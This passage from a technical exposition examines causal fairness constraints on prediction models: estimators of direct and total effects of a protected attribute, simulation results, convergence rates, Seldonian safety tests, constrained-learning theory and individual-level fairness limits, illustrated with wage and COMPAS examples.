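Some wrong propensities are harmless. If the analyst ignores region and uses the overall share, 0.35, as everyone's propensity, both denominators equal 4.40 and the limit holds either way.

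Two theorems give sufficient conditions for Nabi and Benkeser's estimator to work in large samples under squared error. Both assume that the weights are bounded and that the mean of k̂² stays away from zero.

Theorem 11 concerns the limit. The effect of A on f̂* tends to zero if k̂ converges to k, the mean of k̂² converges to E[k²], and θ̂ converges to the effect of A on whatever predictor f̂ converges to. That predictor does not have to be f0. The theorem follows from the identity

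θ(f̂*) = θ(f̂) − θ̂ × E[k k̂] / mean(k̂²).

When k̂ is close to k, the last factor is close to 1, so the remaining effect is about θ(f̂) − θ̂, which is small only if θ̂ is a good estimate of the effect of A on the fitted predictor.

The risk tends to the minimum if f̂ converges to f0, k̂ to k, θ̂ to θ(f0), and the mean of k̂² to E[k²] (Theorem 10).

### Four estimators of the effect

Nabi and Benkeser propose four choices for θ̂ in a setting with two mediators. The versions for the NDE with a single mediator are simpler. Let Δ(m, w) = f̂(1, m, w) − f̂(0, m, w) be the direct effect of A on the fitted predictor at mediator value m and covariates w, and let δ(w) = Σₘ Δ(m, w) γ̂(m|0, w) be its average over the mediator.

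- The plug-in estimator is the sample average of δ(W).
- The inverse-probability-weighted (IPW) estimator is the sample average of k̂Y. It does not use f̂.
- The alternative weighted estimator is the sample average of Δ(M, W)/π̂(0|W), counting people with A = 1 as zero. It does not need γ̂, because people with A = 0 already have the mediators that the NDE calls for.
- The augmented estimator (AIPW) combines the other three. It is the sample average of δ(W) + (1 − A){Δ(M, W) − δ(W)}/π̂(0|W) + k̂{Y − f̂(Z)}.

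The estimators differ in what they need and, more importantly, in whose effect they estimate.

| Estimator | What must be right | Effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | γ̂ | θ(f̂) |
| IPW | π̂ and γ̂ | θ(f0) |
| Alternative weighted | π̂ | θ(f̂) |
| AIPW | Any two of π̂, γ̂ and f̂ | θ(f0) |

AIPW is called triply robust because it tolerates an error in any one of the three fitted models. This is a great advantage for estimating the effect of A on Y, but it can be a drawback for enforcing the limit. AIPW corrects for errors in f̂ and so estimates the effect under the true f0, while the limit applies to a predictor built from f̂.

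Suppose the true effect is 3 dollars, but f̂ comes from a wrong model and has an effect of 2 dollars. AIPW correctly estimates the true effect, so the correction removes 3 dollars and leaves f̂ with an effect of −1 dollar. The plug-in and alternative weighted estimators give 2 dollars, so the correction leaves an effect of zero.

The residual term, k̂{Y − f̂(Z)}, causes the problem. When k̂ is right, this term averages θ(f0) − θ(f̂), the difference between the two targets. Without it, AIPW is a valid estimator of θ(f̂) if either π̂ or γ̂ is right. Using this shortened estimator for both θ̂(f̂) and θ̂(k̂) should therefore keep the NDE within its limit in large samples if either model is right, even if f̂ is wrong.

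Under cross-entropy, the residual term also causes a problem when AIPW is used to guide the grid search for λ, an option Nabi and Benkeser list. If the candidate predictor replaces f̂ in every term, AIPW estimates θ(f0) whatever the candidate is. The estimate then hardly changes with λ, so it cannot guide the search. The plug-in, alternative weighted and shortened estimators do not have this problem.

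AIPW does have one advantage over the plug-in estimator when there are two mediators. If the user forbids the direct path and the path through the second mediator alone, the weight k does not involve the distribution of the second mediator. IPW and AIPW can then reach the lowest risk even if the model for that distribution is wrong, while the plug-in estimator requires that model to be correct.

### Simulations with wrong models

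Nabi and Benkeser tested the four estimators in that two-mediator setting, where the true forbidden effect was about 0.96. They generated 1,000 data sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,600 people, and measured the risk and the remaining effect on a million new observations. The true models for A, both mediators and Y all contained the product of two covariates. They made a fitted model wrong by leaving this product out.

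When every model was correct, all four estimators approached the lowest risk and an effect of zero as the sample size grew. IPW had a higher average risk and a more variable effect than the others.

When only the outcome model was wrong, no estimator reached the lowest risk. The plug-in and alternative weighted estimators still met the limit in large samples, while IPW clearly did not. The result for AIPW was less clear, but the remaining effect seemed to settle above zero. Theorem 11 predicts this pattern.

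When only the propensity model was wrong, IPW performed badly on both risk and the limit. The plug-in estimator controlled the effect reasonably well, even though k̂ was wrong. The alternative weighted estimator apparently did too, although the paper's text has "IPW" here, which contradicts its statement just before that IPW did badly. Logistic regression may partly explain the good control, because its errors average to zero and are uncorrelated with each covariate in the model. Much of the error can then cancel in the mean of k̂², as it does in the regional example when everyone gets the overall share.

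When the model for the first mediator was wrong, all four estimators still came close to the lowest risk, and only IPW had trouble satisfying the limit. Nabi and Benkeser point out that the mediator ratio in k is 1 for everyone with A = 0, however wrong the model is. They expect worse results if the model has larger errors or fewer people have A = 0.

A second experiment used 100 covariates, of which only five mattered, and a true effect of about 1.19. Nabi and Benkeser fitted every model with the LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero and drops many of them. The plug-in and alternative weighted estimators did best at both reducing risk and meeting the limit, with the alternative weighted estimator slightly ahead at every sample size. Nabi and Benkeser had expected AIPW's robustness to help in small samples, but it did not give AIPW the lead. The results with 10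 and 50 covariates were similar.

Shrinkage may explain this. If the LASSO shrinks the coefficients of A and the mediators, f̂ has a smaller effect than f0. AIPW then adds back part of the difference, and the correction removes too much, as in the example with 2 and 3 dollars.

Based on these results, the plug-in and alternative weighted estimators are the better choices for meeting the limit. There is little reason to use IPW, which was the least reliable of the four even when every model was correctly specified.

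### Convergence rates and overlap

Nabi and colleagues derive how fast f̂* approaches f*. Measure the error of an estimate by its root mean square, written ‖·‖. For the ATE,

‖f̂* − f*‖ ≤ C₁ ‖π̂ − π‖ + C₂ ‖f̂ − f0‖,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The NDE adds a similar term for γ̂. The proof ignores the sampling error in λ, which is of order 1/√n for a sample of n people and so rarely larger than the other terms.

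Because the errors add up, the slowest-converging nuisance estimate determines the rate. A correctly specified regression with a fixed number of coefficients has an error of order n^(−1/2), and the errors of flexible learners usually shrink more slowly. If the error of f̂ is of order n^(−1/4), then so is the error of f̂*, even if the propensity is known exactly. With 10,000 people, n^(−1/2) is 0.01 and n^(−1/4) is 0.1.

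The risk converges faster. The geometry of the squared-error problem gives

R(f̂*) − R(f*) = ‖f̂* − f*‖² − 2θ(f0) θ(f̂*) / E[k²].

If f̂* meets the limit, the last term is zero and the extra risk is the square of the error, so an error of order 0.1 adds only about 0.01 to the risk. If some of the original effect remains, the last term lowers the risk, possibly below that of f*. A low risk is therefore evidence that the estimation worked only if the limit also holds.

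Simulations by Nabi and colleagues agree with the theory. With the LASSO, the risk approached its minimum more slowly when there were more covariates. With the highly adaptive LASSO, a more flexible learner, convergence was slower when the true function rose and fell more, as they had expected.

The constants depend on overlap. The proofs assume that the true and estimated propensities stay away from zero and, for the NDE, that the mediator probabilities do too. Dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in it. Overestimating the propensity by 0.01 lowers the weight for someone with A = 1 from 2 to 1.96 if the true propensity is 0.50, but from 50 to about 33 if it is 0.02.

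The NDE is harder to estimate because its weight divides by the product of a propensity and a mediator probability. In the version of the wage example where 98% of men have a degree, the true weight for men without one is 80. A sample of 500 men contains about ten such men, and if the estimate of their 2% share is off by one standard error, the weight becomes 61 or 117.

With θ̂(k̂) as the denominator, the ATE over the sample is exactly zero however erratic the weights are, but the largest corrections go to the people whose weights are hardest to estimate. Poor overlap is therefore more likely to increase the predictor's risk than to make it violate the limit.

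### Doubly robust methods for related problems

Some related methods keep the errors of the nuisance functions from adding up. *Doubly Robust Counterfactual Classification* (Kim, Kennedy and Zubizarreta, 2022) describes a classifier that predicts whether an outcome would occur under a given treatment, for example to estimate a patient's risk if left untreated. The classifier has a fixed number of coefficients, chosen to minimize cross-entropy subject to a set of constraints.

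To estimate each candidate predictor's risk, the method splits the data into groups and, for each group, uses nuisance functions fitted on the others. A formula of the augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) type then combines the treatment propensity with an outcome regression. The error in the coefficients is of order 1/√n plus the product of the two nuisance errors. With 10,000 people and nuisance errors of order 0.1, both terms are of order 0.01.

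A similar formula could not give f̂* this rate, because the two problems have different targets. Kim and colleagues look for the best classifier within a chosen family, which requires estimating only a few coefficients. f* is the best of all functions and contains f0, so estimating f* quickly requires estimating f0 quickly. Kim and colleagues' constraints are also known functions of the coefficients, such as a limit on a coefficient's size, whereas the ATE and NDE depend on the population and have to be estimated.

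Kim and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*, come closer to the present problem. They estimate how a treatment's effect varies between people, using a weighted sum of chosen functions of the covariates. Their limits have the form |E[u(Z) f(W)]| ≤ t, the same as the ATE and NDE limits but with u in place of k. They take this form from Mishler and Kennedy, who proposed FADE, a fair learning method for both observed and counterfactual outcomes.

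In the simplest case Kim and Zubizarreta describe, u compares the average predictions of the two groups, and its only unknowns are the group shares. An ATE limit written with the weight k would also require the propensity.

An analyst who accepts a fixed family of predictors can avoid estimating the propensity. Suppose f is a weighted sum of chosen functions of A and W. The effect of A on f is then the same weighted sum of the effects of A on those functions, which the analyst can average over the sample. Limiting the effect on f therefore puts one linear restriction on the coefficients, and least squares under that restriction gives the best predictor in the family under squared error. This predictor equals f* only if the family contains f*, which requires functions that can reproduce both f0 and the correction.

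### When the population changes

When the limit is on the ATE, Nabi and colleagues distinguish two ways that a change of population can affect the predictor. If f0 or the propensity changes, the predictor no longer has the lowest risk, and if the distribution of W changes, it may no longer meet the limit.

In the regional example, the effects of A on f*, −0.34 dollars in the north and 0.34 dollars in the south, cancel only while half the people come from each region. If the share of northerners rises to 80%, the ATE becomes −0.20 dollars. The change can be much larger when the effects of A on f0 have opposite signs. If those effects are 3 dollars in the north and −3 dollars in the south, f* equals f0 at equal shares, and the same shift produces an ATE of 1.80 dollars.

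Recomputing λ with covariates from the new population fixes this and requires no new outcomes or refitting. For the NDE, a change in the mediator distribution under A = 0 can also make the predictor violate the limit, so the analyst has to check γ̂ too. A predictor that leaves A out needs no such update when the distribution of W changes.

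## How closely the limits hold in finite samples

Under squared error, the estimated predictor f̂* has an ATE of exactly zero over the sample used to choose λ. In the population, its ATE is usually a little above or below zero. Nabi and colleagues measured the gap in simulations, where the true population is known.

### The main simulations

Nabi and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets at each of five sizes (100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 people). They fitted f̂* to every data set, then computed its risk and constraint value on a separate set of a million people, large enough to approximate the population.

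The data had six covariates W, three of them binary, and a binary mediator M that was less likely to be 1 when A = 1. Given A, M and W, Y had a mean of −A + 2M plus a linear function of W, and a variance of 4. The NDE was therefore −1. The path through M contributed about −0.27, which made the ATE about −1.27. The predictor used A and W under the ATE limit, and A, M and W under the NDE limit.

The estimate f̂ came from linear regression and π̂ from logistic regression. The linear model is exactly correct only for the NDE, although Nabi and colleagues describe it as correct for both limits. When M is not an input, the mean of Y includes the probability that M = 1, which follows a logistic curve, so the linear model has a small error.

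With a limit of zero on either the ATE or the NDE, the risk approached its minimum as the samples grew, and the constraint value stayed close to zero with high probability. When Nabi and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.5, the risk approached a lower minimum. Excess risk is proportional to (|θ(f0)| − t)², so a limit of 0.5 leaves 37% of the excess risk of a zero limit for the ATE and 25% for the NDE.

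The experiments at n = 800 also covered a range of bounds. Once the bound exceeded the true effect, the procedure switched to the unconstrained f̂, and the constraint value levelled off at about −1.27.

The effect of A on the predictions varies much more from sample to sample when the procedure returns f̂ unchanged than when it corrects the effect to zero. Without the correction, the effect is the estimated coefficient of A, which depends on the noise in the outcomes and has a standard error of about 0.15 at n = 800. The standard error falls to about 0.003 after the correction.

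### The size of a typical violation

The corrected effect is so precise because, if f̂ is not overfitted, the main remaining source of error is chance differences between the sample and the population. The standard error of the remaining ATE is about s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of f̂*(1, W) − f̂*(0, W) across people.

In the regional wage example, the effect of A on f* is −0.34 dollars in the north and 0.34 dollars in the south, so s = 0.34. With 800 people, the standard error is 0.34/√800 = 0.012 dollars, compared with an original effect of 3 dollars. The share of northerners in such a sample is typically off by 1.8 percentage points, and multiplying this by the 0.68-dollar difference between the two effects gives the same standard error.

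The precision depends heavily on how the effect varies between people. The table compares the three versions of the regional example, assuming the analyst knows f0 and the propensity exactly. The third column gives the increase in risk avoided by using f* instead of leaving A out.

| Effects of A on f0 | s | Risk saved by f* | Standard error at n = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in the north, 4 in the south | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
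| 4 in the north, 2 in the south | 1.66 | 0.56 | 0.059 |
| 3 in the north, −3 in the south | 3.00 | 1.85 | 0.106 |

Here, f* reduces risk the most where the limit holds least precisely. The reduction and the imprecision both result from large differences that cancel between the regions, but not exactly in a finite sample. In the last row, the true ATE of f0 is already zero, so correcting for the sample's chance imbalance between regions introduces an effect of about 0.11 dollars, an error that leaving A out avoids.

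The NDE has a further source of error because the analyst must estimate the mediator distribution under A = 0. In the first wage example, f* predicts 0.25 dollars less for men than for women among people without a degree, and 1.00 dollar more among people with one. A sample of 800 contains about 400 women, so the estimated share of women with a degree has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The two wage gaps differ by 1.25 dollars, so the remaining NDE has a standard error of 0.02 × 1.25 = 0.025 dollars.

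### Flexible learners and wrong models

Nabi and colleagues repeated the simulations with the LASSO on data with 10, 50 and 100 independent normal covariates, of which only five mattered. (Their main text gives 20 for the smallest set, but the supplement and the figure give 10.) The true ATE was about 0.81 and the true NDE was 1. The predictors approximately satisfied the ATE constraint for every number of covariates and every sample size, including 100 people with 100 covariates. The results for the NDE were similar.

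The propensities in this design are more extreme than in the main simulations, so the weights vary more. With the true weights, the standard error of the remaining ATE would be about 0.02 at n = 800, which is still small compared with 0.81.

Both designs favour the method in one respect, because a linear model without interactions gives the same effect of A for everyone, so after the correction the effect varies only because the weights do. The runs with the highly adaptive LASSO are a harder test. They use a single covariate w between −π and π, and the effect of A on f0 is 1 + sin(βw) − cos(βw), which ranges from −0.41 to 2.41. Nabi and colleagues raised β from 1 to 10 to make the function fluctuate faster, and they report that the risk still came near its minimum in moderately sized samples. The ATE is 1 and s is also about 1, so even with perfect estimates of f0 and the propensity, the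 remaining ATE would have a standard error of 0.035 at n = 800 and 0.10 at n = 100.

The limits also held in the runs with wrong models. Nabi and colleagues repeated these runs with a true effect of zero to see whether the correction could leave a larger effect than no correction. The results were similar across the wrong models and the two limits.

In practice, the alternative to f̂* is f̂ rather than the true f0. The protected attribute has some effect on the predictions of f̂ by chance, even when it has none under f0. With an outcome variance of 4 and groups of about equal size, this chance effect has a standard error of about 0.14 at n = 800. The correction removes nearly all of it when f̂ has no interactions, so the effect under f̂* can be closer to zero than the effect under f̂, even when f0 has none.

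### A limit that depends on outcomes

Nabi and colleagues obtained less stable results for a limit called equalized risk in the cases, which requires the average cross-entropy loss among people with Y = 1 (the cases) to be the same in both groups. In the recidivism example, the predictor would have to be equally good, on average, at giving high probabilities to African-American and Caucasian defendants who reoffend.

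The solution has a simple form. Let C be 1/P(A = 1, Y = 1) for people with A = 1 and −1/P(A = 0, Y = 1) for people with A = 0. Then

f_λ = f0 (1 + λC) / (1 + λC f0),

which multiplies the odds f0/(1 − f0) by the factor 1 + λC. Everyone in a group gets the same factor. The two factors must be positive, so λ has to lie between −P(A = 1, Y = 1) and P(A = 0, Y = 1). Nabi and colleagues searched for it over 100,000 evenly spaced values.

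The unconstrained predictor had a difference in risk of about 0.12. In small samples, the corrected predictor sometimes had a larger difference than this. The constraint value also varied widely under looser bounds. In large samples, the variation shrank and the risk approached its minimum.

The formulas for the simulated data suggest that sampling error is the reason. About 40% of people have Y = 1, so a sample of 100 contains roughly 40 such people, split between two groups. The difference in average loss between groups of this size has a standard error of around 0.14, which is larger than the 0.12 difference the procedure is meant to remove. At n = 1,600, the standard error is about 0.035. An ATE limit avoids this problem because checking it does not involve the outcomes.

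### The COMPAS test

Nabi and colleagues also used the COMPAS data to predict reoffending with no direct effect of race. They randomly split the records 100 times into 70% for training and 30% for testing. Using generalized linear models, they estimated the direct effect at 0.044 ± 0.002 before any correction.

One study compared constrained maximum likelihood with two versions of its own method, f̂*, one using generalized linear models for the nuisance functions and the other using Bayesian additive regression trees. Both versions ranked defendants by risk more accurately than constrained maximum likelihood did. In the test data, the direct effect was 0.0013 ± 0.002 under constrained maximum likelihood and "an absolute zero" under f̂*.

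This difference is weak evidence that f̂* controls the effect better. Constrained maximum likelihood only had to keep the estimated effect within 0.001 of zero, and the best solution normally lies on that bound because removing more of the effect would reduce the fit. Most of the 0.0013 is therefore probably the effect that the bound allowed, and the remaining 0.0003 is small compared with the variation across splits.

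The zero may result from how it was calculated. Nabi and colleagues measured the direct effect with the plug-in formula, and the search for λ brings the same quantity to zero. If λ was chosen using the test set's covariates, the measured effect has to be zero, apart from error due to the grid spacing, however wrong γ̂ is. If λ was chosen using the training set, the measured effect would generally be small but not exactly zero, although it might round to zero.

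In either case, the calculation cannot detect an error in γ̂. The analyst in the earlier example who overestimated the share of women with a degree would report an NDE of zero when the true value was −0.15 dollars. Fitting a new mediator model to the test data would reveal the error, unless the new model had the same flaw. The simulations are better evidence that the limit holds, because Nabi and colleagues knew the true mediator distribution in them.

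### Staying inside a bound

When the unconstrained effect is larger than the bound t, the procedure sets the estimated effect of f̂* to exactly t. The true effect is then t plus a sampling error that is about equally likely to be positive or negative, so f̂* exceeds the bound in about half of all samples. With more data, the violations get smaller but remain about as frequent.

In the regional wage example with a bound of 0.50 dollars, the effects of A on f* are 0.05 dollars in the north and 0.95 dollars in the south, so s = 0.45. With 800 people, the standard error of the ATE is 0.016 dollars. The true ATE exceeds 0.50 dollars in half of the samples and 0.516 dollars in about one sample in six.

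The analyst can keep the true effect within the bound t in about 95% of samples by choosing λ so that the estimated effect plus 1.645 standard errors equals t. Here, this lowers the target for the estimated effect to 0.474 dollars and raises the excess risk by about 2%, from 1.22 to 1.25.

No margin can guarantee an effect of exactly zero, because the estimate will almost never equal zero exactly. The user can only state a range. In the zero-limit version of the example, the true ATE would be within 0.024 dollars of zero in about 95% of samples.

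These calculations treat the predictor as fixed, but the same data usually determine f̂, λ and the standard error. A flexible learner can then make the effect look smaller or more precise than it is. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, avoid this by testing the predictor on data that played no part in training it. The user specifies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which must not exceed zero, and the largest acceptable probability δ of a violation. The algorithm has three steps:

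1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on g. Return the candidate if this bound is at most zero, and otherwise return "no solution found".

Such algorithms are called Seldonian. For an upper limit t on the ATE, g is θ(f) − t. The second step needs its own margin, because a candidate whose true effect is only 1.645 standard errors below the bound would fail the test half the time. If the analyst in the regional example splits the 800 people equally and wants a 90% chance of passing, the target falls to about 0.42 dollars and the excess risk rises to about 1.30, which is 6% above its value with no margin.

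The ATE suits this kind of test because the average of f(1, W) − f(0, W) in the second part estimates it without bias and can be computed from covariates alone. The analyst can therefore keep most of the complete records for training.

The NDE is harder to test. If the propensity is known, the alternative weighted estimator described earlier gives an unbiased estimate. In observational data, the analyst has to estimate the propensity, so the stated confidence level depends on that estimate being accurate.

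The amount of data needed also depends on the choice of confidence bound. Hoeffding's inequality is valid at every sample size but uses only the range of the variable. If f predicts a probability, the difference between its values at A = 1 and A = 0 lies between −1 and 1. Using Hoeffding's inequality to show with 95% confidence that the ATE is within 0.05 of zero would take almost 3,000 people, even if the estimate were exactly zero. With Student's t-test, fewer than 20 would be enough if the standard deviation of the difference is 0.1, although the test's normal approximation is doubtful in so small a sample. In an earlier preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas and others acknowledged that exact bounds can require an impractical amount of data, and used the term "quasi-Seldonian" for algorithms that rely on approximate bounds from the t-test or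 the bootstrap.

Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on records of 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting grades in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian versions of regression kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05, with approximately 95% probability. (This is not a causal limit, and f* can break it, since removing an effect shifts the average error in opposite directions for the two groups.)

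They then predicted whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness, with δ = 0.05. Across 250 trials, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five. Two existing methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one. The Seldonian algorithms returned solutions with reasonable amounts of data and lost little accuracy.

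The 5% is a proportion of all samples, including those for which the procedure returns no predictor. Among the predictors it does return, the proportion that break the limit can be higher. If every candidate had a true effect just above the limit, nearly all would fail the test, but every one that passed would break the limit.

According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one that someone else has already trained. For the ATE, the closed form for f̂* avoids this limitation, because the analyst can take any existing predictor that uses A and W, apply the correction with a margin, and run the safety test on the result.

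### Guarantees from learning theory

A safety test checks a single predictor, whereas learning theory studies whether a training method will produce a good predictor given enough data. The standard guarantee, called "probably approximately correct", is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is within some ε of the minimum. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, study the corresponding problem with constraints, where the learner must also come close to meeting the limits. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves such bounds on both the excess risk and the constraint violation for a method that adds a penalty to the usual multipliers.

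Such a guarantee allows the effect to exceed t by a small amount. A user who cannot accept this has to set the bound below t in advance.

Chamon and Ribeiro's result for the empirical dual problem requires the losses and the set of candidate models to be convex, a condition neural networks do not satisfy. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to non-convex losses. It assumes uniform convergence, meaning that sample averages are close to population averages for all candidate models at once.

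These results cover inequalities, such as |θ(f)| ≤ t, but not equalities, such as θ(f) = 0. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) gives two reasons why equalities need a separate theory.

The earlier proofs require at least one predictor that satisfies every limit strictly. A predictor with no effect does this when the bound is positive, but no predictor can satisfy an equality strictly. Rewriting the equality as two inequalities, θ(f) ≤ 0 and −θ(f) ≤ 0, or as θ(f)² ≤ 0 does not help.

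The second concerns approximating f* with a model that has finitely many parameters. Under an inequality, the theory can use a slightly tighter limit for the ideal predictor, so that a nearby model still meets the original limit. Under an equality, a small approximation error in either direction violates the limit. The analyst then has to adjust the parameters to restore it, and the size of the resulting change in the predictions depends on how sensitive the predictions are to the parameters.

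Barthakur and Chamon assume that the model class can reach every constraint value in some small range around zero, both in the population and in the sample. This replaces the assumption that some predictor satisfies the limits with slack. It is a mild requirement for the limits considered here, because adding sA to a predictor raises both its ATE and its NDE by s, so any regression with a free coefficient on A can reach these values.

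Their main theorem bounds the difference between the lowest risk that the model class can achieve under the limits and the value of the dual problem computed from data. For a single equality, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ and is

(1 + |λ₁|) L ν + L L′ R(ν) + (1 + |λ₂|) ζ(n, δ).

Here ν is the distance from the ideal predictor to the nearest model in the class. L bounds how fast the losses change with the predictions, and L′ bounds how fast the predictions change with the parameters. R(ν) is how far the parameters may have to move to restore the limit after a small violation, and ζ is the largest likely gap between a sample average and a population average. λ₁ is the multiplier for the ideal problem. The model class has one multiplier in the population and another in the sample, and λ₂ is the one with the larger absolute value.

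A richer model makes ν smaller but usually makes ζ larger, which is the standard trade-off between approximation and estimation. The limit adds a multiplier, λ, which measures how strongly the risk responds to the limit. In the regional wage example with a zero limit, λ is 1.17, so ζ is multiplied by 2.17, compared with 1 when there is no limit.

The theorem does not show that the trained model meets the limit. Barthakur and Chamon note that several models can minimize the penalized risk at the best multiplier, and that some may break the constraints. For the ATE and NDE, this problem cannot arise when f may be any function, because the penalized risk then has a single minimizer f_λ for each λ under both squared error and cross-entropy. It can arise with a neural network, where different parameters can give similar penalized risks but different effects.

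One experiment applied the method to the COMPAS data under demographic parity, which requires each group to receive positive predictions at the same rate as the whole population. Like a causal limit, this non-causal one can be imposed as an exact equality or with a tolerance. Each of 10 random splits used 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing. The exact equality gave the smallest gap between the highest and lowest group rates, but a tolerance of 0.0001 gave about the same gap and indistinguishable multipliers. With a tolerance of 0.01, both the gap and the multipliers were noticeably different.

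Another constraint required every group to have a chosen rate of positive predictions. At a rate of 0.5, test accuracy was the same as under demographic parity, and the gaps between groups were similar. Rates of 0.1 and 0.9 produced classifiers that gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

If the model class is fixed, more data may not bring the violation to zero. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, point out that the approximation error in earlier guarantees remains however large the sample is. They avoid it by letting the model class grow with the sample, slowly enough that estimation errors still shrink. The remaining gap depends on the problem itself and is zero if the dual function is differentiable. For the ATE and NDE under squared error, the dual function is a parabola in λ, so this gap does not contribute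 to the violation.

Rahimi and colleagues also prove that, for the very rich classes they study, no single sample size guarantees a risk close to the minimum for every population, even without constraints. The ATE limit is easier to verify, because a Hoeffding test on separate covariate records is valid at any sample size and for any population, even if the predictor is poor.

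## What a limit on an average effect leaves unprotected

Requiring a zero ATE or NDE constrains only one number, so the predictor can still treat particular people in many different ways. The regional wage example shows this once we add wage levels to the differences. Suppose people with A = 0 earn an average of 20 dollars an hour in the north and 10 in the south. As before, people with A = 1 earn on average 2 dollars more in the north and 4 dollars more in the south.

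| Group | Share of population | f0 | f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, A = 0 | 0.25 | 20 | 21.17 |
| North, A = 1 | 0.25 | 22 | 20.83 |
| South, A = 0 | 0.40 | 10 | 10.73 |
| South, A = 1 | 0.10 | 14 | 11.07 |

### Effects that cancel

The effects of A on f* in the two regions are −0.34 and +0.34 dollars, which cancel. In the north the effect has changed sign, so the group that f0 favoured by 2 dollars now gets less than others in the region.

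This can happen even if A has the same effect on f0 for everyone. Nabi and Benkeser give an example with one covariate x, spread evenly between −2 and 2, where A = 1 becomes more common as x rises. The effect of A on f0 is 0.75 at every x. Under f*, it is 0.22 at x = 0 and −0.52 at both ends of the range, so the correction has made the effect vary with x. Using f* lowers the mean squared error by only 0.007 compared with leaving A out.

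The obvious remedy is to divide the population into strata and require a zero average effect in each. Under squared error, the excess risk is then the average over strata of θᵥ²/E[k² | v], where θᵥ is the average effect of A on f0 in stratum v. With one stratum per region, this is (2²/4 + 4²/6.25)/2 = 1.78. Leaving A out gives the same excess risk, because the best predictor under a separate limit at every value of W does not use A.

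Limiting the NDE within each stratum of W may be too coarse. The first wage example has no covariates, yet f* still treats men and women with the same education differently. To prevent this, the limit must also hold at each value of the mediator, as the zero-slope condition in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* does.

### Limits for individuals

If only the direct path is forbidden, leaving A out of the predictor protects every individual. Leaving A out is not enough when forbidden paths also run through mediators that the predictor uses. The effect on a person then depends on the values those mediators would have had if that person's A were different, which nobody observes.

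*Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for yes-or-no decisions. It compares the decision a person would get under A = 0 with the one they would get if A switched to 1 along the forbidden paths only. The "probability of individual unfairness" is the probability that these two decisions differ.

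Under the usual assumptions, the data reveal how common a positive decision is in each scenario, but not how often the two decisions differ for the same person. If p and q are the two rates of positive decisions, a limit on the average effect requires p = q. This allows many people to gain from the switch as long as equally many lose. Chikahara and colleagues prove that the probability of individual unfairness is at most

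2{p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)},

which is twice the value it would have if the two decisions were independent. During training they add the expression in braces to the loss as a penalty.

In experiments on synthetic data, Nabi and Shpitser's limit brought the average effect close to zero, but the effects still varied widely with people's features. The new penalty brought both the average and the variation close to zero.

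However, the bound can be small only if nearly everyone gets the same decision. When p = q, it equals 4p(1 − p), so it falls below 0.1 only if the classifier gives a positive decision to fewer than 2.6% of people or to more than 97.4%. A sharper bound would not help much. If p and q are both 24%, the bound is 0.73, and the true share of people whose decisions differ could still be as high as 48%. Chikahara and colleagues acknowledge that a very strong penalty pushes p and q towards both being 0 or both being 1, and that their condition may be too severe.

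They nevertheless describe the loss of accuracy as slight. On the Adult data, accuracy was 83.2% without a limit, 81.2% with Nabi and Shpitser's limit and 75.2% with the new penalty. The last figure is no better than always predicting a low income, so the penalty seems to have removed most of the classifier's usefulness on these data. On a German data set of loan applicants, the corresponding accuracies were 81%, 78% and 75%.

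A high bound is also weak evidence of unfairness. A classifier that ignores A and every mediator on a forbidden path treats nobody differently, but its bound is still 0.73 if it gives 24% of people a positive decision.

Guldogan and colleagues instead assume enough about the causal model to calculate what each person's features would have been under a different A. Their method uses an existing predictor, without retraining it, to produce a set of plausible outcomes designed to contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. For each candidate outcome, they measure how badly it fits under every value of A, changing the features to match, and combine the results, for example by averaging. The combined score is the same whichever value of A the person actually has, so the set is the same too. In their experiments, the sets were only modestly larger than ordinary prediction sets.

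### Who bears the correction

In the regional example, southerners with A = 1 are 10% of the population but account for 49% of the excess risk. Their predictions fall by 2.93 dollars, while no other group's predictions change by more than 1.17 dollars.

Worse overlap concentrates the correction on fewer people. Suppose people with A = 1 make up only 2% of southerners instead of 20%, so that they are 1% of the whole population. The correction then lowers their predicted wage from 14 dollars to 8.55 and changes no other prediction by more than 0.22 dollars. Their predicted wage is now 1.56 dollars lower than that of other southerners, which offsets the 1.56-dollar advantage that northerners with A = 1 keep. The excess risk falls from 1.76 to 0.33.

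Nabi and Benkeser call this advantage a "blessing of positivity violations" ("positivity" is another name for overlap). They concede that the correction falls mostly on some groups, and that a statistically optimal solution may not be optimal in practice. They recommend checking which groups the correction disadvantages and considering limits conditional on covariates.

People with a rare combination of A and W can also gain a lot. In Nabi and Benkeser's example, few people with x near 2 have A = 0, and f* raises their prediction at x = 2 from 0.90 to 2.02. People with A = 1 and the same x get a prediction of only 1.50.

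Conditional limits help because each person's correction then depends on the effect at that person's own covariates. If the analyst leaves A out in the version with 2%, the prediction for southerners with A = 1 falls from 14 to 10.08 dollars. This is still a large change for a small group, but it only removes their advantage, without pushing them below their neighbours. The excess risk is 0.66, twice that of f*.

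### The gap that remains between groups

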